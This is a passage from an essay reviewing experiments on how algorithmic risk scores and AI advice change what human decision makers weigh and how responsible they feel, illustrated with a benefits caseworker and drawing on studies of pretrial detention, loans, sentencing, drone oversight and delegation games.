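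In each setting, about half the participants saw a risk score and half did not. The score was a percentage in steps of ten, with no advice on what to do. Three quarters of all participants made decisions about 30 people each, and the rest estimated the risk of 40 people each. About 18 participants estimated each defendant's risk with the score, and about as many did so without it. Green and Chen averaged the estimates separately for each defendant, with and without the score, and used each average as the perceived risk for participants who made decisions about that defendant under the same condition.

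They then calculated how the chance of detention rises with perceived risk. In their model, if p is the probability of detention and r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, then

- without the score, ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.74 + 0.60r
- with the score, ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.88 + 0.87r

If the score had affected only people's estimates, the two equations would be the same. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent (r = 3), the right-hand side is −0.94 without the score, which corresponds to a 28 percent chance of detention. With the score it is −1.27, or 22 percent. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 60 percent, the score raises the chance of detention from 70 to 79 percent. The curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42 percent, so the score makes detention less likely for defendants below that point and more likely for those above it.

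| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% | 65.0% | 85.2% |

The loan curves show that, at every level of perceived risk, people who saw the score refused more applicants than people who didn't. For example, say people without a score put an applicant's risk of default at 40 percent, and the score lowers this estimate to 30 percent. If the score changed only the estimate, her chance of refusal would fall from 14.7 to 8.7 percent. On the curve for people who saw the score, it rises to 18.8 percent, even though she looks like a safer borrower.

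Something similar happened to loan applicants on average. The score lowered the estimated risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet refusals hardly changed (22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it). Green and Chen also simulated decisions about 4,231 further applicants. Better estimates alone would have cut refusals from 22.2 to 14.9 percent, but with the change in weighting, refusals were 23.2 percent. The paper reports the difference between these last two figures, 8.3 percentage points, as a reduction in government aid. Compared with having no score, aid fell by only one percentage point.

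In the pretrial setting, the score made participants more lenient overall. Detention fell from 47.7 to 45.5 percent for Black defendants and from 38.7 to 35.9 percent for white defendants. In a simulation with 4,375 defendants, the change in how participants weighted risk, taken alone, lowered detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, which widened the racial gap by 1.9 points. Participants had judged Black defendants somewhat riskier on average, so fewer of them stood to benefit when decisions depended more strongly on risk.

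Participants did not seem to notice the change in themselves. Those who saw a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who saw none. When Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among the aims a judge should pursue, both groups gave about 26 to the defendant's freedom. An office would probably not detect such a change by asking its caseworkers whether the flag had changed their priorities.

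### Weight, attention and numbers

The experiment measured how much weight participants gave to risk, which is not quite the same as measuring what they noticed. The defendants' profiles gave their age, race, gender, alleged offense and criminal record, but nothing like the hospital letter. The tutorial described the hardship of detention only in general terms. Participants who gave more weight to risk therefore had no specific facts about a defendant's family to overlook.

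The pretrial result also has a less worrying explanation. If people trust their risk estimates more when they have a score, low-risk defendants will do better and high-risk defendants worse, as they did here. Green and Chen reply that participants with a score reported no more confidence than the others, and that confidence cannot explain the loan results. They add that the effect on policy would be the same either way. But the effect on moral perception would differ, because someone who relies more on a well-founded estimate hasn't necessarily lost sight of the defendant's liberty. The curve could also steepen without any change in how individuals weigh risk if the score made participants' estimates more alike, because the average estimate would then predict each person's decision better.

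In the loan setting, the weak point is that one group's estimates stand in for another's. Participants who estimated risk could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, which gave them a reason to follow the score, while those who made decisions had no such bonus. Refusals stayed roughly the same, as they would have if the decision makers had mostly ignored the score. Green and Chen consider that explanation implausible because refusals rose for almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell. But if the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a rise for about half of them. The decision makers did not ignore the score completely, since applicants whose estimated risk fell more tended to get better outcomes. The true change in weighting may still be smaller than 8.3 points suggest.

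If scores change what decision makers attend to, the reason may be that scores are numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people had to trade one good thing against another. In one, 1,000 participants chose between a cheap hotel and a better, more expensive one. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 51.6 percent chose the better hotel. When the prices appeared as numbers and the ratings as stars, only 33.0 percent did. Numbers had the same effect on choices about job candidates, public works and real donations to charity, and when people saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it.

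Chang and colleagues think that people give more weight to numbers because numbers are easier to compare. People who saw a restaurant's price as a number did not call price more important, just as Green and Chen's participants did not say that risk mattered more to them. A file with a fraud score presents the risk as a number but describes the child's illness in a paragraph. If Chang and colleagues are right, a handwritten "87" from a supervisor would have much the same effect as an "87" from a program. Green and Chen had no group that received the number from a person, so their experiment cannot show whether it mattered that the number came from a machine.

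A caseworker may also follow the score to protect herself. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) formally models people who treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it, like a doctor who fears the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. Such a caseworker could understand everything in the hospital letter and still suspend the payments. The model implies that people will respond too strongly to recommendations, and that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by withholding its advice. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, and its model fits an office better than it fits online participants, who had no career to worry about and received no recommendation.

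### Law students and judges

Two experiments on sentencing used people closer to the courts. In the first, which Green and Chen summarize, 83 law students each sentenced two men who had stolen jewelry worth $100,000. One was a middle-aged executive whom a risk instrument rated as low risk. The other was an unemployed 21-year-old who had dropped out of high school and was rated moderate to high risk. All the students read the same life stories, but only 40 saw the risk ratings. Of the 43 who did not see the ratings, 17 gave the executive the longer sentence and 13 gave it to the younger man. Of the 40 who did, 8 gave the executive the longer sentence and 23 gave it to the younger man.

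In the second, *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written drug case. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was poor or fairly affluent, and whether the file included risk assessment information. The figures below are the probabilities of a jail or prison sentence, taken from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

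| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The information didn't make the judges harsher overall, since the average for the two defendants is about 53 percent in both columns. But it reversed which of them was more likely to go to jail. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges saw poverty as a hardship that partly excused the crime until the file drew their attention to risk, and then saw it as a sign that the man would offend again. If so, the judges' moral perception changed, because they saw the same fact differently.

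The researchers also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same risk score as more alarming when the defendant was poor. In that case, the judges' estimate of the risk changed, but the weight they gave it may not have. The experiment compared only the sentences judges gave, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The law student experiment has the same problem, since a student who was harsher on the younger man may have come to see him as more dangerous or to care more about danger.

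The change in the estimate would not need to be large. On Green and Chen's curve for people who were not shown a score, about ten extra points of perceived risk raise detention from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. That curve describes laypeople deciding about pretrial detention, so it gives only a rough idea of the size. A researcher could find out what happened with the judges by repeating the experiment and asking a separate group of judges to estimate the risk.

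Skeem and colleagues deliberately chose a borderline case and warn that their experiment may overestimate the effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine* that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. The experiment isolates the effect of the particular value an algorithm supplies from the effect of having algorithmic input at all. It is therefore better suited to studying how professionals use a number than whether seeing one changes what they care about. Testing for that change requires a comparison with professionals who see no number.

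### What affected people say is lost

People subject to automated decisions often describe a loss that sounds much like a failure of attention. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies in which people read about fictional cases where a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, raised a driver's insurance premium, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account. Participants worried that such decisions were arbitrary, judged a person by generalizing from others, and were an affront to dignity.

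In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) tested a similar complaint in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 university employees. In the first laboratory experiment, 199 working adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, chosen either by an algorithm or by the division managers. They rated the algorithm's process as less fair (4.21 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.50). They also thought it gave less consideration to qualities such as leadership and attitude (4.53 against 5.43, d = 0.66), although they believed it considered more factors in total.

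The university employees read about a new way of deciding on raises and layoffs. They too rated an algorithm as less fair than a human resources team, but the difference was small (3.35 against 3.52, d = 0.11). They also rated a process that relied on numbers, such as hours worked, as less fair than one that relied on qualities such as leadership, and this difference was slightly larger (3.30 against 3.58, d = 0.18). A human team that relied on numbers lost approval as well, so part of the complaint is about the use of numbers and would apply even without software.

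Newman and colleagues say that they study how affected people perceive the process, so none of this is evidence about what decision makers see. Participants in the first experiment knew only that the managers took "a variety of factors" into account, and they assumed that leadership was one of them. Real managers might have relied on hours worked. Newman and colleagues also allow that an algorithm may be able to take context into account. In the benefits office, the mother could feel reduced to a percentage even if the caseworker had read every page of her file, or feel well treated by a friendly clerk who never opened it.

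Her complaint may still be justified, since people can have a claim to a respectful process, whatever the official is thinking. Researchers can also use complaints like hers to decide what to look for. If employees fear that nobody considers their leadership, an experimenter can put evidence of leadership in a file and check whether managers who are given a score still mention it.

"Dehumanization" can mean removing the human presence from a decision or seeing the people affected as less than human. *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem* discusses a survey of 484 human resources professionals, whose most common ethical worry about hiring algorithms was that they would dehumanize recruitment. Fritts and Cabrera take this in the first sense. They argue that it is still ethically suspect, because an algorithm replaces the recruiter's values with artificial ones. This resembles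 the change in weighting that Green and Chen measured, but Fritts and Cabrera are concerned with algorithms that replace recruiters, and their argument is philosophical and doesn't measure what recruiters value.

### Scores that point to a need or correct a prejudice

Defenders of risk scores can reply that people also misjudge others without a score. Green and Chen's own data support them. Without a score, participants put the average loan applicant's risk of default at 38.5 percent, when about 15 percent of the applicants in the sample had defaulted. The score brought these overly harsh estimates closer to the truth. In the pretrial setting, participants with a score less often detained people who would have kept to the terms of their release (24.4 percent, against 26.9 percent without it). If giving more weight to risk keeps more harmless people out of jail, it is hard to call the change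 a moral loss without explaining what was lost.

Green and Chen argue that how much risk should count against liberty is a political question, and that a score may change the balance without anyone voting on the change or noticing it. This is a good reason to test scores before adopting them. But the argument would apply equally if the change were an improvement, so it does not show that participants saw defendants less well.

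*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which non-experts granted or denied parole, with and without an AI's recommendation. In a further treatment, participants also saw a chart of the AI's overall bias, which made their decisions fairer. Because the chart described the AI's bias, the result is better evidence that people can adjust for bias in an AI's recommendations than that AI can correct human bias.

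A score can also draw attention to someone in need. In child protection, a high score means that a child may be in danger. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that an algorithm reduced harm to children, perhaps because workers spent less time searching for data and had more time to think. The fraud score in the benefits office estimates only the risk that the mother poses to the office. A second program could estimate how badly a suspension would hurt each family, so that the caseworker had numbers for both fraud and hardship. Chang and colleagues found that people chose differently when only one side of a trade-off was given as a number than when both were, so a hardship score might restore some of the balance.

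A second score, for hardship, would also turn a child's illness into another percentage, which is how people in the studies by Binns and Newman objected to being treated. A caseworker who sees a hardship score of 90 might open the letter to find out why, or might feel that she no longer needs to. The office could test this by giving the hardship score to only some caseworkers and recording who opens the letter.

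## Whether decision makers still feel responsible

A caseworker may understand exactly what a suspension would do to the family and still press "suspend" because she feels that the program made the decision and she is only passing it on.

People can feel more or less responsible than they are. Philosophers commonly hold someone responsible for a bad outcome only if her actions caused or contributed to it (the causal condition) and she understood enough of the situation to know what she was doing (the epistemic condition). A caseworker who can only confirm a suspension of payments that a program has already carried out does not meet the causal condition. One who cannot find out why the program flagged a claim may not meet the epistemic condition. If these caseworkers feel less responsible than they did before their office bought the software, they are right. The worrying case is a caseworker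 who could have kept the payments going, knew enough to do so, and no longer feels that the decision is hers.

### Displacing and diffusing responsibility

Bandura listed eight forms of moral disengagement, ways people avoid reproaching themselves for harm they do. For example, they may describe the act in harmless language, play down its effects or blame the victim. Two of the eight concern responsibility.

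Displacement of responsibility occurs when a person feels less responsible because she sees someone or something else as having made the decision. Soldiers who say they were only obeying orders displace responsibility onto their superiors. A caseworker who tells the mother that "the system stopped your payments" displaces it onto a program. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when a person feels less responsible because several parties contributed to the decision. An engineer chose the data, a manager set the threshold, the program calculated the score and the caseworker clicked, so each person can truthfully say that others took part.

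Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested diffusion of responsibility in a 1975 experiment. People who shared responsibility for a punishment with a group chose stronger electric shocks than people who were individually responsible for it.

A program is hard to hold responsible because it cannot apologize, lose its job or go to prison. People who delegate a decision to one might therefore still feel responsible themselves. They might also find it easy to blame the program, since it cannot object. Researchers have found signs of both, depending largely on what they compared.

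### Asking people and timing them

Asking people is the simplest way to find out whether they feel responsible, but those who expect blame have a reason to say they had no choice, and those who want to look conscientious have a reason to overstate how responsible they feel.

Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. When people press a key on purpose and a tone follows, they judge the delay to be shorter than when somebody else moves their finger, an effect called intentional binding. Participants typically estimate the delay in milliseconds over dozens of trials, and researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign of stronger agency. Because nobody has mentioned responsibility, participants have little opportunity to adjust their answers to seem more or less responsible.

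Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this measure to examine the excuse of only obeying orders. Participants took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press one key to harm the victim and earn extra money, or another key to do no harm. The harm was a financial loss in one group and a painful electric shock in another. The shocks were real, unlike those in Milgram's experiments. In half of the experiment, the agent chose freely. In the other half, the experimenter stood beside her and told her each time which key to press. A tone followed every key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds.

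Agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders were about the same as for movements they had not made themselves. The difference between free choice and orders did not depend on whether the agent had harmed the victim on that trial, so receiving orders seems to have mattered more than what the orders were. In a second experiment, participants also rated how responsible they had felt, averaging 87 percent when they chose freely and 35 percent under orders.

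This time, participants' self-reports and time estimates agreed. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* reports that participants gave longer time estimates when following orders, even though they never changed places with the victim. The effect therefore doesn't depend on having just suffered the same treatment.

A program that recommends a suspension is a much weaker influence than an experimenter standing next to someone and giving orders. The comparison fits better if the manager requires caseworkers to suspend every claim that scores above 80. Even then, a caseworker who felt fully responsible would not necessarily be kinder. On average, participants who chose freely took money in 34 of 60 trials and gave shocks in 31 of 60. In the second experiment, where those who chose freely reported feeling 87 percent responsible, they gave shocks in 19 of 60.

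### Overseers with one button

In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble and handed over control. The participant then saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

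People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less about the situation. But they made the best and fastest decisions, since the only action left was usually the right one. People with two actions did not make significantly better decisions than people with six.

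Restricting the overseer's options improved safety only when it left her nothing to decide, and at that point she also stopped feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues reasonably ask why a human should then be there at all.

The tenth flight also shows that having a choice can make people feel more responsible even when it gives them no control over the outcome. Every available action ended in a crash, yet people with two or more buttons felt more responsible for it than people with one. An office could exploit this by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor morally responsible. A caseworker who can only "suspend" or "refer for investigation" might feel about as responsible as one with six options, even if neither button lets her act appropriately on the hospital letter.

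Part of the drop may simply reflect participants' earlier mistakes. People with one button had almost no opportunity to crash a drone during the first nine flights, while people with more buttons made mistakes and may have had these in mind when they answered questions about "the crash". The AI also never removed the right answer in those nine flights, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseeing an AI that regularly leaves people with a bad option.

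Faas and colleagues are inconsistent about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. They write in their abstract that judgments about the responsibility of the AI and its developer did not differ between the groups. In their results section, they again report no difference for the developer, but they report a significant effect for the AI (H = 11.35, p < .01), with a difference between people who had one button and people who had six (p < .02). This matters for Bandura's theory because if people with one button held the AI more responsible, they displaced responsibility onto it. If their view of the AI did not change, they felt less responsible without holding anyone else they were asked about more responsible.

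### Cadets with aggressive and cautious AI

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure with military cadets. The cadets played drone operators on a battlefield and decided whether to attack, based on whether enemies were present and whether an attack risked collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. Only some of the trials were morally difficult.

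The AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets said they felt less responsible with either AI. Intentional binding, however, indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials.

The cadets reported less responsibility when they had an AI than when they had none, and their implicit agency was higher for difficult decisions than for easy ones. Because these are different comparisons, they don't show that the cadets were denying a responsibility they felt. An honest cadet could feel more involved in difficult decisions and also think that an adviser shares responsibility for whatever the cadet decides.

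Researchers also disagree about why a moral conflict should affect the sense of time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, cite the view that guilt about a serious outcome strengthens the felt connection between the act and its effect. Their own experiment, however, fits this view poorly. They told 27 participants that certain key presses would give a stranger electric shocks, and played a pleasant or an unpleasant sound after each key press. When following orders, participants judged the delay between key press and sound to be shorter if the sound was pleasant, which would mean more agency for the better outcome. The sound made no difference to how much control they said they had, and only free choice raised those ratings. So the two measures gave different results here too, in an experiment without an AI adviser.

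Some psychologists doubt that intentional binding measures agency. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019) that, in virtual reality, the perceived interval between cause and effect shortened just as much when participants performed no action, provided that what they saw and felt was otherwise the same. On that evidence, people may judge any cause and effect to be closer together in time than they are, even when they played no part in the cause.

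Intentional binding also stops working when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action, as Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) note in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*. The mother loses her money days after the caseworker clicks. The method could show how closely the caseworker connects her click with a sound from the computer, but not with a family that runs short two weeks later. To study that second connection, researchers have to rely on what she says and does.

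Cadets may also experience their own actions differently from other people. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, repeated the coercion experiment with 38 junior cadets and 39 civilian students. The civilians showed a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The junior cadets showed no difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Senior cadets, who were further along in officer training, showed the same pattern as civilians. The researchers compared different people instead of following the same cadets through training, so they can't be sure that training caused the difference. But results from cadets may depend on how long they have served, and may not carry over to a benefits office.

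### Giving the orders

Unlike the caseworker, the manager who sets the threshold gives instructions to the machine instead of taking advice from it.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied that position with a simple game in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In their second experiment, 50 people moved a character left or right to collect points. In one version, they pressed an arrow key, the computer announced the direction in a synthetic voice, and the character moved. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

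Participants showed intentional binding between their key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. Choosing the direction did, however, strongly affect their answers when the researchers asked them directly whether they had caused the movement. They mostly said yes if they had used an arrow key and no if they had used the space bar.

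Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a machine does on their behalf should get them to stop and reflect, because people will not feel responsible by instinct. The finding about instinct is less secure than the finding about what people said. Before testing for binding, the researchers statistically removed the effect of the delay's true length, which centers the remaining errors on zero. The data therefore don't show that binding was absent for the movement as clearly as they show that it was weaker than for the voice. The loss in the study was also only ten points in a game, which is much less serious than stopping someone's income.

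Still, the difference between the keys suggests that how specific an instruction is may affect whether people feel responsible for the result. A manager who tells a program to suspend every claim above 80 is like someone pressing an arrow key, and she would probably admit that she caused the suspensions. She might not admit it if she told the program to "reduce losses from fraud" and let it choose the families. Vague goals like this also make it easier to cheat through a machine.

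Replacing a human subordinate with a machine may matter less than expected. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) found that people who ordered someone else to give painful shocks had a reduced sense of agency, as did those who obeyed. The 2022 experiments added a robot, a mechanical device that pressed the button. In one of them, 48 people could order shocks in exchange for money. On average, they ordered 22.5 shocks out of 60 when a human carried out the order and 22.6 when the robot did, and their sense of agency did not differ between the two conditions.

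Caspar and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 commanders and compared them with people from an earlier experiment who had delivered the shocks themselves. In some comparisons, the commanders' brains responded less strongly to the victim's pain in regions that other studies have linked with empathy. But the commanders did not order significantly more shocks than the others had delivered, so they may have felt less for the victim without treating him worse. The samples were small, however, and came from separate experiments. These results suggest that acting through an intermediary, whether a person or a machine, weakens people's involvement.

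### An AI as a colleague

Some recent experiments seem to show the reverse of displacement. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to consider a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI, and the scenarios did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100. The table shows the share they gave to a particular human, who was sometimes an employee in the story and sometimes the participant.

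| Mistake | Participants in the study | Human judged | Share with a human colleague | Share with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified client records | 602 (with the row below) | An employee | 51 | 65 |
| Filing error | 602 (with the row above) | An employee | 54 | 65 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | 296 | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
| Discriminatory lending | 601 (with the row below) | An employee | 55 | 64 |
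| Discriminatory lending | 601 (with the row above) | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

In every case, people gave the human a larger share when the other team member was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing the AI as less free to act on its own. In the one study that measured this perception, it accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses (publicly commit to them in advance), but the result appeared four times.

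The slider makes the result look stronger than it is. Because the two shares had to add up to 100, participants could only give the AI less responsibility by giving the human more. Someone who thought that a human colleague bears responsibility and a program bears none would move the slider towards the human, even without thinking that the human had done anything worse. In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI still took slightly less than half of the responsibility themselves.

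These findings are compatible with those from the cadets because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, whereas Salatino and colleagues compared AI support with no support. In Bandura's terms, people shift some responsibility onto a machine, but less than they would onto a person. A caseworker might feel less responsible with the program than when she worked alone, but more responsible than if a human colleague had given her the same advice.

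The share of responsibility people assign to an AI probably depends on how human it seems. In the first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as a photo program that labeled African Americans as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8 percent to the AI, 40 percent to the programmer and 35 percent to the company. People who thought the AI had more of a mind assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company.

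As with the lending teams, a larger share of the blame for one party left less for the others. Joo then ran an experiment that varied how the AI was presented. Some participants read that it was a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Seeing more of a mind in the AI again led people to blame it more, and this time the blame did not have to add up to a fixed total. A company might therefore benefit from giving its fraud program a name and a personality, although the evidence that people then blame the company less is only correlational.

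People can also feel that a decision is their own when a machine has influenced it. Participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* who had followed an AI's moral reasoning did not feel they had given up control, and one said "the authorship was mine". A caseworker who is sure that a decision was her own may therefore be wrong about how she reached it.

### How others assign blame

Whether or not decision makers feel responsible, they may expect other people to blame them, or to accept the machine as an excuse. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether people accept that excuse. First, 60 participants chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while a climate charity received 40. Before choosing, some read advice from a human or from the language model GPT-4 that recommended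 either the selfish or the generous option.

A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each kind of decision maker, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point they spent took three points from the decision maker. The table gives the average number of points spent.

| What the decision maker did | After no advice | After advice to be selfish | After advice to be generous |
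|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Shared with the charity | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment of selfish people by about one point, or a fifth. Observers paid for about the same amount of punishment whether the advice came from the AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35 points). They did assign selfish people slightly more of the responsibility when the adviser was an AI (64 percent) than when it was a human (62 percent). This small difference is in the same direction as in the lending studies, and was also measured on a scale where giving one party more responsibility leaves less for the other.

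The result in the bottom row of the table is less obvious and perhaps more relevant to an office. Observers punished people who shared with the charity after advice to be selfish slightly more than people who shared without any advice. They seem to have held ignoring the advice against them a little, even though sharing was the decent thing to do.

Outside the laboratory, the person closest to the machine may receive far more blame than she deserves. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

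One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that it had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand, and they lost control. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that the machinery helped create the situations in which they made them, and that people looking for someone to blame notice human error more easily.

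*Who is controlling whom?*, an article on AI in security, describes the same danger for people who keep the formal power to decide but struggle to control a fast and unpredictable system. They risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes. The article considers reversing the roles, so that a human acts and the AI monitors her. This would connect the moral decision more closely with the person who carries it out, but under the AI's supervision she could also come to feel she is only following orders.

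The experiments do not test for the crumple zones in Elish's cases, where a human receives more blame than her control and knowledge justify. Nyilasy and colleagues show that people assign a human more responsibility when her partner is an AI, but their participants had no reason to think she was innocent. To test for a crumple zone, researchers would have to describe an overseer who plainly could not have prevented the harm and see whether observers blame her anyway.

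### Whether the prospect of blame makes people more careful

An office could respond to this by making caseworkers personally answerable for every suspension. Leib and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to use AI as an excuse if they realize that others will punish them anyway. Their experiment did not test this, because all the decision makers knew that observers could reduce their earnings, so there was no comparison group.

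Older research gives the idea some support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students work with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Expecting to explain themselves seems to have made them check other information, as a caseworker would have to do to find the hospital letter. But the students were dealing with instrument readings, so the experiment shows more vigilance and not necessarily more concern for people.

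The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that its effects depend largely on its form. People think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain how they reached the decision, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to provide it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they mostly defend what they have already done.

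A caseworker may feel very responsible, but mainly for the office's money and her own career. If she overrides a fraud score of 87 and keeps paying a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, an auditor can find the score in her records and ask why she ignored it. If she suspends an innocent family's benefits, she can cite the same score in her defense, and the family may never complain. Fear of blame will therefore make her follow the program more closely, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of people who treat a recommendation as the safe default.

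The office could instead ask her to explain, before each suspension, what in the file counts against it. Reading the hospital letter would then be her best protection against blame. This would work only if she had time to read the file and a button that let her keep paying. Laws that require human oversight do not always guarantee these. Without them, a caseworker who expects blame can do little except record that she had no choice.

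## Telling a machine to do what one would not do oneself

The manager who sets the threshold in the benefits office can stop a hundred families' payments without opening a file. She might refuse to cut off a sick child's family herself, yet tell a program to "reduce losses from fraud" and let it determine whose payments stop. People passed unpleasant choices to subordinates long before they had software, and economists have reproduced this in games played for real money.

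### Hiring someone else to be selfish

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber report three experiments in which players either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher summarize the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

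Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to know whether the people who lose out accept this division of responsibility. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player, the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or give himself and a second player 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One receiver, chosen at random, could then give up a point to take up to 7 points from the others. A point was worth about $2.40.

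| Who chose the unfair split | Points the dictator lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A computerized die, after the dictator delegated (separate group) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who delegated to the second player received about 70 percent less punishment for the same unfair split. They seem to have expected this, since 56 percent delegated when receivers could punish and only 17 percent did when receivers could not. Delegating also earned dictators the most, 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When another group played ten rounds, receivers kept punishing mainly the second player, and delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

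The die resembles a machine more than the second player does, because it has no intentions and gains nothing. Dictators who left the choice to the die lost more points than those who left it to a person, but fewer than the 4.64 lost by dictators in the same group who chose the unfair split themselves. So delegating to a mindless device excused them a little. This was partly justified, since everybody knew the die had a six in ten chance of picking the fair split. Families have worse odds of a fair outcome when a fraud program is set to save as much money as possible.

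People can blame an intermediary for harm she had no power to prevent. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that receivers punished selfish dictators less when the dictators acted through someone who could only choose between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished this powerless intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose an unfair outcome directly. The extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. The result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although no machine was involved. It suggests that a manager who gives a caseworker only two bad options may shift some of the blame to her.

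### Moral cost and the die roll

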